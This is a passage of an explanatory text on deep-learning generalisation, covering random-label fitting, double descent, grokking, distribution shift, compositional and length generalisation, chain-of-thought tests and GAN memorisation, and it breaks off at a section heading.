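Data augmentation trains the network on altered copies of the examples with the same labels. A common recipe for CIFAR-10, whose pictures are 32 by 32 pixels, adds a four-pixel border, crops the picture back to its original size at a random position and mirrors half of the results. There are 9 × 9 possible positions, each with or without mirroring, so each picture has 162 versions. Unlike the other controls, augmentation adds knowledge about the problem, in this case that a shifted or mirrored cat is still a cat. The same recipe would be harmful for letters, because mirroring turns a b into a d.

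Choosing the settings of these controls by validation error is a control too, since it rejects versions that overfit.

### Networks that can memorise everything

A common explanation used to be that networks generalise because their architecture and overfitting controls prevent them from memorising the training set. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested this by replacing the labels of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures with random ones. A small version of the Inception image network, with 1.65 million weights, still reached 100% accuracy on the training set. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, which is chance level for ten classes.

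They then trained networks on the true labels, with random cropping (a form of augmentation) and weight decay switched on or off. These are the test accuracies:

| Network | Cropping and weight decay | Cropping only | Weight decay only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 89.05% | 89.31% | 86.03% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet | 81.22% | 79.66% | 77.36% | 76.07% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | – | – | 53.35% | 52.39% |
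| Fully connected, one hidden layer | – | – | 50.39% | 50.51% |

All of these networks fitted at least 99.8% of their training sets. Cropping raised test accuracy by three to four percentage points and weight decay by at most 1.6, while the choice of architecture changed it by more than thirty. Early stopping did not help on CIFAR-10.

The controls mattered more on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network reached 77.84% accuracy with augmentation, weight decay and dropout together, 72.95% with augmentation alone and 59.80% with no controls. Stopping the run with no controls at its best point would have given 63.16%. Zhang and colleagues used the test data to find that point, so this is an upper limit on the gain from early stopping. They did not test dropout by itself on the true labels.

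The experiment rules out the explanation that these networks generalise because they cannot memorise. The architecture, number of weights and training method were the same for true and random labels, so these alone cannot explain why the networks generalised in one case and not the other. The experiment also shows that some classical guarantees are uninformative for these networks. Rademacher complexity, for example, measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. For networks like these it is close to its maximum, so the resulting bound on the error is too weak to exclude any error rate.

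Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples with d inputs each. For 50,000 three-colour images of 28 by 28 pixels, that is 102,352 weights. The small Inception network has sixteen times as many.

The controls are therefore unnecessary for good generalisation on these data sets, but they can still help, as the 18-point difference on ImageNet shows. They can also limit memorisation. AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit the random labels, but Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted them.

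### Better generalisation after a perfect fit

Textbooks used to teach that test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model grows, falling while the model captures more of the real pattern and then rising as it fits more of the noise. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), Belkin, Hsu and colleagues showed that test error can fall again as the model keeps growing, a pattern they named double descent.

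Their clearest example is a two-layer network in which the first layer is random and fixed, so training adjusts only one coefficient per feature. They trained it on 10,000 MNIST digits. As they added features, the test error fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 features, the interpolation threshold, where the model could first fit every training label exactly. At that threshold, the model could not classify new digits. With more features, the error fell again, to below its earlier minimum. For an ordinary network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits, the error peaked at about 40,000 weights, or roughly 50 hidden units.

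A case with a single training example shows why models generalise worst at the threshold. Suppose the correct output is 1 and the features are drawn at random from a standard bell curve. With one feature of value x, the only exact fit has the weight 1/x. The size of this weight exceeds 10 when x is between −0.1 and 0.1, which happens 8% of the time. With two features there are infinitely many exact fits, and the one with the smallest weights has a weight vector of length 1/√(x₁² + x₂²), which exceeds 10 only 0.5% of the time. Very large weights can produce extreme predictions for other inputs, so surplus features make a perfect fit safer if training picks a solution with small weights. Gradient descent does this in linear models when it starts from zero.

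In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern in modern architectures. They trained ResNet18 image networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, with 15% of the labels replaced by random ones. Test error peaked at the width just large enough to fit the training set. With large networks and noisy labels, test error could also fall, rise and fall again during a single training run.

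"Deep Double Descent" defines effective model complexity as the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. It hypothesises that test error can rise when this number is close to the actual number of training examples. An odd consequence, confirmed by experiment, is that more data can hurt performance. Some translation models did worse with 18,000 training samples than with 4,000, because the larger set was close to the most they could fit.

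Double descent is strongest when some labels are wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues found that with clean labels, ResNets' test error plateaued on CIFAR-10 but still peaked on CIFAR-100. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) reports no double descent over training time in ResNet18 when fewer than 2.5% of the labels were noisy. Early stopping at the best moment often removes the peak too, so people who use it may never see double descent. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), mathematicians can now describe the double descent curve exactly for linear regression, random features and kernel methods, but have no complete theory of it for deep networks.

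Grokking is a more extreme delay between fitting and generalising. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots, to fill in tables of arithmetic. One table covered division modulo 97, in which whole numbers wrap around to 0 after 96, and had 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol and trained on a random half of the table. It fitted that half almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of learning until 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to become nearly perfect.

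*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports that researchers analysed a network trained on modular addition and found that it represented numbers as rotations around a circle and added them by adding the angles. This rule lets the network fill in entries missing from its training data, which it could not do by only memorising the half of the table it was trained on. This is strong evidence that training can replace memorisation with a rule. But the missing entries were chosen at random from the same table, and their symbols appeared in other entries used for training, so this is still same-source generalisation.

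Overfitting controls can greatly affect how much data a network needs to generalise and how long it takes. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data needed on a task about permutations of five objects, compared with most other measures. *Omnigrok* (2022) predicts that the time to generalise is inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay, and this roughly held in its experiments except at very high and very low settings. In *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), enough dropout removed the delay, and generalisation came within 1,000 steps.

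Later work has made grokking look less dependable. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that networks learning addition modulo 97 grokked only within a narrow range of weight decay, and that too little or too much prevented generalisation. Power and colleagues' division network generalised without weight decay, so that range cannot hold for every architecture and length of training. But their network for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 never generalised within the allotted training time, even when trained on 95% of the table.

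### Wilson's case that old theory is enough

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that random-label fitting and double descent require no new theory and are not unique to neural networks. The central idea is a soft inductive bias, which favours simple functions without ruling out complicated ones.

Wilson's example is a polynomial of very high degree with a penalty that grows with the power of x. If the data lie on a straight line, the exact fit with the smallest penalty is that line, but if they are pure noise, the polynomial uses its higher powers to fit them exactly. This behaviour, which nobody finds mysterious, matches that of the networks in the random-label experiment.

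The formal part of the argument uses a bound that depends on the function a network has learned and not on all the functions it could have learned. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here n is the number of training examples, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces the trained network, given its architecture. Nobody can compute K, but the size of a compressed file of the network, after a small correction, is an upper limit on it.

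With 50,000 examples and δ = 5%, the formula guarantees a true error within 10 percentage points of the training error if the network can be compressed to about 180 bytes. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten classes needs at least 166,000 bits, because running it on the pictures recovers all the labels. The square root is then about 1.07, so the upper limit on the error is 107%, which guarantees nothing. The formula therefore distinguishes the network trained on real labels from the one trained on random labels, which Rademacher complexity cannot do. Refined versions give useful limits. Wilson cites one of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights.

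Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) reply in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that this leaves a gap in the explanation. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and the bound is tight only if the networks that fit the data happen to be short in the chosen language. That condition is an assumption about the data. They argue that the preference amounts to a substantive claim about which functions tend to be right, and that calling it "simplicity" makes it sound like a general principle of good reasoning.

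Both sides seem right, but about different questions. The bound can certify a particular network after training, and it shows that fitting noisy data perfectly does not contradict established mathematics. It does not explain why training on photographs produces networks that compress well. Wilson points to evidence that both networks and real-world data are biased towards short descriptions, but calls it an open question why this bias seems stronger in larger networks. The bound applies only to new data from the same source as the training data.

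### The controls when the source changes

A validation set drawn from the same source as the training set contains the same patterns, including those that will not hold elsewhere. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a data set called Waterbirds to study such patterns. They pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, mostly putting waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

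Suppose two classifiers differ only in their accuracy on waterbirds on land, which is 90% for one and 30% for the other. On a validation set with the same proportions as the training set, their overall accuracies differ by 0.7 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for chance. On a set of photographs showing only waterbirds on land, they differ by 60 points.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) show in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that this situation is common. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. Such models can behave very differently in use, even if they differ only in the random seed, the number that sets arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. They found examples in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing,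 predictions from health records and genomics. These models need not be overfitted in the usual sense, since each does well on new data from its source. More validation data from the same source are therefore little help, as with the sine and its Taylor polynomial.

Sagawa and colleagues tested whether stronger controls protect the group on which a classifier does worst. Besides Waterbirds, they used CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which the classifier had to tell blond from dark hair and blond men were rare. They compared plain training, which minimises the average loss, with group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the highest group loss and requires training data labelled by group. The strong weight decay was 10,000 times the standard setting for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA.

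| Data set | Control | Plain training, average | Plain training, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard weight decay | 97.3% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong weight decay | 95.7% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard weight decay | 94.8% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong weight decay | 95.8% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
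| CelebA | Early stopping | 94.6% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With plain training, the stronger controls worsened performance on the worst group. A heavily penalised network cannot fit every example, and it fits the rare ones poorly because they hardly affect the average loss. With group DRO, the same controls helped a great deal. Without them, the network fits every group's training examples almost perfectly, so the method has almost no loss to redistribute. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that regularisation (their term for such controls) matters for the worst group even where it makes little difference to the average.

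The CelebA figures also show how a validation set can mislead. With plain training, strong weight decay raised average accuracy by one point but lowered worst-group accuracy by more than three. Anyone choosing by average validation accuracy would probably have picked strong weight decay.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) qualifies the success of methods like group DRO. Most earlier methods lost accuracy on the worst group when the rare group changed between training and testing, for example in its mix of bird species. The paper also discusses a known error in Waterbirds, which labels three species of landbird as waterbirds. The exact percentages are therefore somewhat uncertain, but the mislabelling can hardly explain a gap between 21% and 85% on the same pictures.

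Every group in these experiments was present in training, if only in small numbers. What differed between training and test was the groups' proportions, so the results are not evidence of out-of-distribution generalisation in the strict sense. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, studied the harder case in which the test data come from a domain absent from training. They compared nine algorithms on seven data sets under equal conditions and found that careful plain training matched the best specialised methods.

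PACS, a standard data set for this problem, contains art, cartoons, photographs and sketches. The network trains on three of these styles and is tested on the fourth. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists an average accuracy of 85.5% for plain training, with 97.2% on photographs but only 79.3% on sketches. SagNet, the best of the ten older specialised methods listed beside it, averages 86.3%. Mixup, a form of augmentation that blends pairs of training pictures, averages 84.6%. Group DRO, which improved accuracy on waterbirds on land, averages 84.4%, slightly worse than plain training. It protects the worst of the known groups but gives the network no information about what an unknown group will look like.

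Plain training can select a model that fails in many domains. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) illustrates this with two models. One has an error of 30% in every domain, and the other has no error in half of the domains and 50% in the rest. Plain training selects the second because its average error is lower, at 25%, even though it is no better than guessing in half of the domains if the task has two equally common labels. Yet in practice, specialised methods have not reliably outperformed plain training. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls the strength of plain training a persistent puzzle and cites a 2025 result in which a better-tuned version, ERM++, beat all recent methods on the same benchmark.

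Part of the difficulty is choosing which version of a trained network to use. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider an algorithm for new domains incomplete unless it includes a rule for this choice. In *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022), versions that scored well on validation data from the training domains often did badly in the new domain, probably because the validation data contained the same misleading correlations as the training data. Using data from the new domain to choose avoids this problem, but the domain is then no longer unseen.

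## Experiments that change the test data

PACS changes the whole style of the pictures at once. Other researchers have made smaller and larger changes to the test data, beginning with one that they tried to keep as close to zero as possible.

### Test sets rebuilt by the original recipe

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets of 2,000 pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Researchers had been tuning models on the old test pictures for almost a decade, so the published accuracies might have been too high. Recht and colleagues took the new pictures from the original sources, the Tiny Images collection for CIFAR-10 and the photo site Flickr for ImageNet, and followed the original labelling instructions.

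Every model did worse on the new pictures:

| Data set | Model | Original test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best network | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet | Best network | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Chance cannot explain drops this large, because the sampling error with 10,000 pictures is at most about one percentage point. Tuning on the old test pictures is also an unlikely explanation. Later models had more opportunity to benefit from such tuning, so they should have lost the most accuracy, but they generally lost less. Each percentage point gained on the old test set went with a gain of about 1.69 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 points for ImageNet. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

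The remaining explanation is a difference between the pictures themselves. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of their candidate pictures, they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly. They had meant to measure same-source generalisation but instead measured a small distribution shift, a difference between the source of the training data and the source of the data a network is given later. Two careful teams following the same procedure could produce a shift this small by accident, yet it lowered the best ImageNet network's accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

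### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same regularity under larger shifts. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each model's accuracy on changed data against its accuracy on new data from the training source. They rescaled both axes with the inverse of Φ, so that the step from 50% to 84% is as long as the step from 84% to 97.7%. On these axes, the models often fell close to a straight line. The R² in the table is the share of the variation that the line accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit.

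| Training source | Changed test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt test set | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test pictures with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | The rebuilt test set of Recht and colleagues | 0.996 |
| Satellite pictures, 2002–2013 | Pictures from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | Other cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 |
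| Wildlife photographs | Other cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |

Optimists can point to the slope of these lines, which shows that a model that gets better on its own source also gets better on data that nobody tuned it for, so it has learned something that does not depend on the details of one collection. Sceptics can reply that accuracy on the changed data is usually lower, and that hardly anything the experimenters tried closed the gap. On CIFAR-10 and its rebuilt test set, changing the model size, the overfitting controls, the length of training or the number of training examples moved models along the line but not off it. The same line also fits nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a new picture by finding the most similar training pictures. Deep networks are more accurate than these classifiers, but on this evidence they handle a shift no better than their accuracy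 on the original test data predicts.

Both readings are correct. Researchers can use a line like this to predict how well a model will do on the changed data, but only after testing other models on that data. The line does not show whether a network has learned what a cat is or compares pictures very well.

The regularity also has exceptions. On Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images, models that were 95% accurate at the training hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance level) to 95% accurate at a new hospital. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. The linear relationship also did not hold for CIFAR-10 pictures with added Gaussian noise, or for wildlife photographs when Miller and colleagues split them differently into training and test data.

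*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can make models with higher accuracy on the training source less accurate elsewhere. To fit a wrong label, a model needs some detail that sets that example apart, and a detail unrelated to the right answer may change freely in a new source. The problem was milder on Waterbirds and CelebA, where average accuracy was a poor guide to accuracy on the rarest group.

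### Wildlife models in new places

The size of the gap matters to ecologists, who use networks to identify animals in pictures from camera traps, cameras that take a photograph when something moves. In the commentary *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, published in PLOS Biology, O’Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) argue that benchmark scores are a poor guide to how well such models will do at a new site. Their main example is a network trained on more than 3 million camera-trap pictures from 18 studies across the United States. It was about 97% accurate on data from the sources it was trained on, but as little as 36% accurate on other data sets from the same region.

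Tabak, Norouzzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms*, describe the model behind those figures and report more mixed results. The model was 91% accurate on pictures from Saskatchewan, Canada. On the Missouri data set, where it did worst, the right species was among its top five guesses only 65% of the time. A second model from the same project had the easier task of telling pictures with animals from empty ones, and it transferred much better than the species model, with 91% to 94% accuracy on data from three countries.

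An ecologist may not notice the failures. Katie Murray, one of the commentary's two authors, warned in the University of Exeter press release *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren't as smart as we think* that a model can work badly but seem "very confident in its conclusions". This is a warning, not a measured result. Part of the reason a model can seem confident is that a typical species classifier divides a total probability of 100% among the species on its list. *Is conservation AI ready?*, a study of species identification in Colombia, notes that such a system may give an animal missing from the list the most similar label available, unless it can abstain.

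Kang and colleagues found that predictions on unfamiliar inputs tend to drift towards a cautious constant, but there are exceptions, and this may be one. An unlisted deer looks much like a listed one, so it may match the patterns in the network strongly enough to produce a confident answer.

O'Shea-Wheller and Murray go too far in concluding, as a general claim, that most, if not all, current measures of transferability are severely misleading outside narrow settings. For the pretrained wildlife models of Miller and colleagues, accuracy at familiar cameras was a fair guide to which model would do better at new ones, although not to how well it would do. On either view, O'Shea-Wheller and Murray are right that anyone who wants to know how a model will perform at a site should test it on labelled pictures from that site.

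### Familiar words in new combinations

The changes so far affect how the inputs look, but in language researchers can keep the words the same and change only how they combine. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built a small artificial language called SCAN for this purpose. Its 13 words form 20,910 commands, each with one correct sequence of actions. "Jump left" means turning left and then jumping, and "jump thrice" means jumping three times. A person who knows "run", "run twice" and "jump" will understand "jump twice" at once.

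Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command word by word, and searched through 180 designs. They divided the commands into training and test sets in different ways:

| Commands in the test set | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random 20% of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need more actions than any in training | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", seen only alone in training | 90.3% |
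| Combinations with "jump", seen only alone in training | 1.2% |

The random split measures same-source generalisation, and the networks needed little data for it. One network trained on 4% of the commands got about 93% of the rest right. The other splits require out-of-distribution generalisation, because the training source never produced commands like those in their test sets.

The gap between "turn left" and "jump" shows that the networks relied on training examples that used an action in many contexts. The action of turning left also occurs in training commands such as "walk left", whereas the action of jumping occurred only with the bare command "jump". Lake and Baroni compared the internal representations of the commands on a measure where 1 means the same direction. The representation of "run" was close to those of "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65), but the nearest neighbour of "jump"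 was "run", at only 0.15. The network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs, so it did not apply what it had learned about them to "jump". Adding 8 combined commands with "jump" to the training set raised accuracy to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%.

The test may not be fair. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that a network trained only on SCAN may lack any evidence that jumping is the same sort of thing as walking. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a reply to their study, argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), a follow-up to the original study, introduced splits in which the network has seen each word combined with others, and only a particular phrase, such as "jump around right", is new. Recurrent networks generalised more often on these splits, but still did not follow consistent rules.

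Changing the architecture helped. In *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019), a network with separate parts for syntax and word meaning did substantially better than other recurrent networks. Convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together, also did better than recurrent ones. However, *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that the convolutional networks' errors followed no pattern, which suggests that these networks had not fully learned any of the rules.

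Changing the training helped more. Lake and Baroni had suggested in 2017 that a network might learn to combine words if it practised on many small languages with similar rules. In 2023 they reported in Nature that this works with an ordinary transformer. The meanings of the words changed between training episodes, so the network could not memorise them and had to infer them from a few examples. It then made errors on fewer than 1% of the held-out "jump" commands, but it still failed on SCAN commands that needed longer sequences of actions. The result refutes the claim that neural networks cannot combine familiar parts in new ways. It leaves open how far the network generalised beyond its training data, because it had practised this skill thousands of times during training.

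### Longer sequences

Length is a useful test because the rule stays the same while the inputs fall outside the training range. In the SCAN test, the training commands needed at most 22 actions and the test commands needed 24 to 48. The best network's accuracy was only 20.8%, partly because it stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni forced it to produce the right number of actions, its accuracy rose to 60.2%, but still fell with length, from about 96% at 24 actions to 23% at 48.

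Addition shows the problem more clearly, since the method taught in school works for numbers of any length. A transformer takes in all the symbols of a sum at once and uses a code for each position to tell them apart. In "57 + 68", the units digits are the second and fifth symbols, but in a longer sum they are in other positions, which may not have occurred in training. Writing the answer from left to right, as is usual, adds to the difficulty because the first digit can depend on a carry from the units column. For 999 + 1, the network has to work out the whole sum before writing anything.

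Both problems have remedies. If the network writes the answer backwards, each new digit depends only on two digits and a carry, as in the addition taught in school. In *Position coupling*, Cho and colleagues (2024) gave digits of the same place value the same position code, so that all the units digits share one code and all the tens digits another. The network can then learn one local rule and apply it along the whole number. A small transformer trained this way on numbers of up to 30 digits could add numbers of 200 digits. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) combined a suitable position code with a changed data format and reached 2.5 times the training length. But success varied greatly with the random starting weights and the order of the training examples, although both had mattered little for sums of familiar length.

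*On the Abilities of Mathematical Extrapolation with Implicit Models*, by Tsai, Decugis and colleagues, compared ordinary networks with implicit models, which compute until the result satisfies an equation rather than using a fixed number of layers. The implicit models did much better on mathematical problems outside the training range.

These results show that transformers can generalise to lengths outside their training data. However, people who knew the rule supplied part of the solution, as they did with the Fourier coordinates for the sine and the built-in minimum for shortest routes. It is harder for a network to learn without that help that units belong with units.

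### Step-by-step reasoning on changed tasks

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, a practice called chain-of-thought reasoning. If the steps follow general rules, the method should still work when the problem changes. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training models from scratch on data they controlled completely. The models had between 62,000 and 3 billion weights, and the data consisted of letter strings transformed by two operations. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate string as well as the answer.

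The models got 100% of answers right on familiar combinations. When they were trained on three of the four possible pairs of operations and tested on the fourth, such as moving a letter twice, they got 0.01% completely right. They wrote the intermediate string correctly every time but then gave the wrong answer, apparently because they continued as in the most similar pair from training.

On a different split, models made the opposite error. They were trained on the two operations in one order and tested on the reverse order, which gives the same result. They got every answer right but every intermediate step wrong, because they carried out the steps in the order they knew. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the written reasoning produced it, and correct steps don't reliably lead to a correct answer.

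Changes in length and format also caused errors. Models trained on strings of four letters got none right with three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. Inserting, deleting or replacing symbols in the question steadily lowered accuracy. However, the models quickly learned a previously unseen operation when examples of it made up only about 0.015% of the data in further training.

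Zhao and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning reproduces patterns from the training data and fails when the problem differs from those patterns. They support this with a theorem of the older kind described earlier, which includes a penalty for the distance between the sources of the training and test data. But such a theorem sets only an upper limit on the error. The sets of four-letter and five-letter strings do not overlap, so the distance takes its maximum value and the limit exceeds the largest possible error. The theorem then allows any result, including perfect generalisation, so the evidence for the conclusion comes from the experiments.

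Small models trained on two operations may tell us little about large language models. The small models are more likely to lack varied training data than size alone, since the larger models in the experiment failed in the same way as the smaller ones. A model trained on much of the internet has seen thousands of procedures that people repeat, reorder and apply to longer inputs, and it may have learned from them that operations can be combined freely. The transformer that Lake and Baroni trained in 2023 had many opportunities to learn this and succeeded, whereas the models of Zhao and colleagues had none.

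Zhao and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They also fine-tuned two pretrained language models, with 8 billion and 14 billion weights, on the letter problems and saw similar declines. This strengthens the result, but fine-tuning on a narrow task can over-specialise a model to that task. The experiment does not show how the same model would handle a new procedure explained in plain language. It establishes that training on worked examples is not enough to produce general rules, but leaves open whether broad training is.

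### Easy questions in several versions

Current models can at least be tested on fresh questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and each solved at least one question in every family when given several tries. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family.

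Part of the drop is simple arithmetic. A model that answers each of four unrelated questions correctly 97% of the time would get all four right only 89% of the time, so the lower figure does not by itself show that the models know one version of a question and not the next. Kelly and colleagues also kept a newly written question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, so the test overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general.

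Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text. The best models' accuracy does not collapse when someone rewords an easy question, which counts against the strongest sceptical claims. But their performance is less even than one would expect from someone who had understood the question, and it is most uneven when they have to look at a picture.

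### When the training data is unknown or vast

Recht and colleagues could build a meaningful test because they knew where the ImageNet pictures came from, and Lake and Baroni knew every command their networks had seen. Nobody outside the companies that build the leading language models has comparable knowledge of their training data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure how far a question lies from that data. Without this measurement, researchers cannot tell whether a correct answer shows out-of-distribution generalisation or recall of something similar, or whether a wrong answer reflects an unfamiliar problem or a mistake on a familiar one.

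Writing new questions rules out exact copies in the training data, but not similar questions. A question about mugs and steam may be worded in a new way even though thousands of training examples ask about objects in pictures. Kelly and colleagues began by collecting failures that people had shared on social media, which model developers can also read. They have published only about 20% of their questions, which makes it harder to train later models on the rest but does not stop anyone from training on similar ones.

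For the same reason, an improvement is hard to interpret. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models made significant progress on the test within six months. The scores could have risen because the models became better at answering questions in general, or because their training came to include more questions like these.

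## Whether GANs learn a distribution or copy examples

Researchers who train a generative adversarial network (GAN) usually have all of its training pictures, so they can check directly whether it copies them. These checks test only same-source generalisation, which for a GAN includes how many different pictures it can produce.

Mathematically, an ideal GAN trained on a finite set of examples would only copy them. This gives reason to doubt popular accounts, which tend to assume that the output is new. Bruner (2017), in *Finding meaning in generative adversarial networks*, describes the images such methods produce as brand-new, and takes the variety of digits drawn by one GAN as a sign of how deeply it understands them.

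### How a GAN trains

The generator G turns a list of random numbers, z, into a picture, G(z). In Bruner's example, 100 random numbers become a 28-by-28-pixel picture of a handwritten digit. The discriminator D takes a picture x and returns D(x), an estimate of the probability that x came from the training data rather than the generator.

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set up the training as a contest over a single number:

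V = average of log D(x) over real pictures + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated pictures

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it, which makes this a minimax problem. One round has three steps:

1. The computer draws a batch of real pictures and a batch of random lists, and the generator turns the lists into pictures.
2. The discriminator's weights move one gradient step in the direction that raises V.
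3. The computer draws new random lists, and the generator's weights move one step in the direction that lowers V.

For the last step, the computer works out how a slight change to each pixel of a generated picture would affect the discriminator's score, and then how each of the generator's weights affects those pixels. Early in training, the discriminator gives generated pictures scores so close to zero that changes to the generator barely affect V. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggest raising log D(G(z)) instead of lowering log(1 − D(G(z))). When a generated picture has a score of 1%, this makes the gradient 99 times as large.

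For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

where p_data(x) and p_g(x) are the probability densities of x under the data source and the generator. If a certain kind of picture is three times as common in the data as in the generator's output, its score is 3/4. Against this discriminator, the generator does best when the two distributions are identical. Every score is then 1/2, and V = 2 log(1/2), or about −1.39. Any other generator gives a higher V.

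Goodfellow and colleagues also prove that training converges to this point, but only in an idealised setting. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) notes that the proof requires updating both players directly as functions, whereas gradient descent can only change their weights.

### Copying without seeing the data

The generator never receives a training picture. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that this may be a statistical advantage, since training does not copy parts of the pictures directly into the generator's weights. This does not mean that a generator cannot copy at all.

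A generator can copy training pictures it never receives, because the discriminator does receive them and the gradients that pass through it carry information about them. Suppose the training data consist of the single number 5 and the generator currently outputs 2. If the discriminator gives higher scores to numbers closer to 5, its gradient at 2 pushes the generator's next output slightly higher. Repeated updates can bring the output to 5, even though the generator never received that number.

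With a finite training set, copying is the best solution. The average over real pictures in V is an average over the n training pictures, so p_data gives each of them probability 1/n and everything else probability zero. The theorem about the best generator also holds for this distribution, so the best generator outputs each training picture with probability 1/n.

A generator that produced perfect new photographs from the true source would get the worst possible value, V = 0, because an unrestricted discriminator could give every training picture a score of 1 and every other picture a score of 0. The copying generator gets −1.39. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, show that replacing this objective with the Wasserstein distance, a popular alternative, does not remove the problem. A generator that memorises the training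 set can still score almost perfectly under the new objective while remaining far from the true source.

Ian Goodfellow, the lead inventor of GANs, acknowledged in his episode of the *Lex Fridman Podcast* that the way for a generator to become unbeatable in the GAN game is to "literally memorize training examples". Any novelty in a GAN's output must therefore come from the limits of the networks and of the training. The discriminator has a finite number of weights, and training alternates between the two networks instead of perfecting the discriminator at each round. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that perfecting it each time would cause overfitting on a finite data set.

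Memorising the training data may also be harder for a generator than producing realistic pictures it has not seen, an argument that *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) attributes to Nagarajan and colleagues. Goodfellow pointed out in the interview that this does not explain why the new pictures look right, and he did not think anyone had a good answer. He thought part of the answer was the convolutional architecture, which is useful for filling in missing parts of pictures even before it has learned anything. The architecture has an inductive bias towards functions that suit pictures, which he warned may not help with other kinds of data.

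### How a small set of pictures can pass

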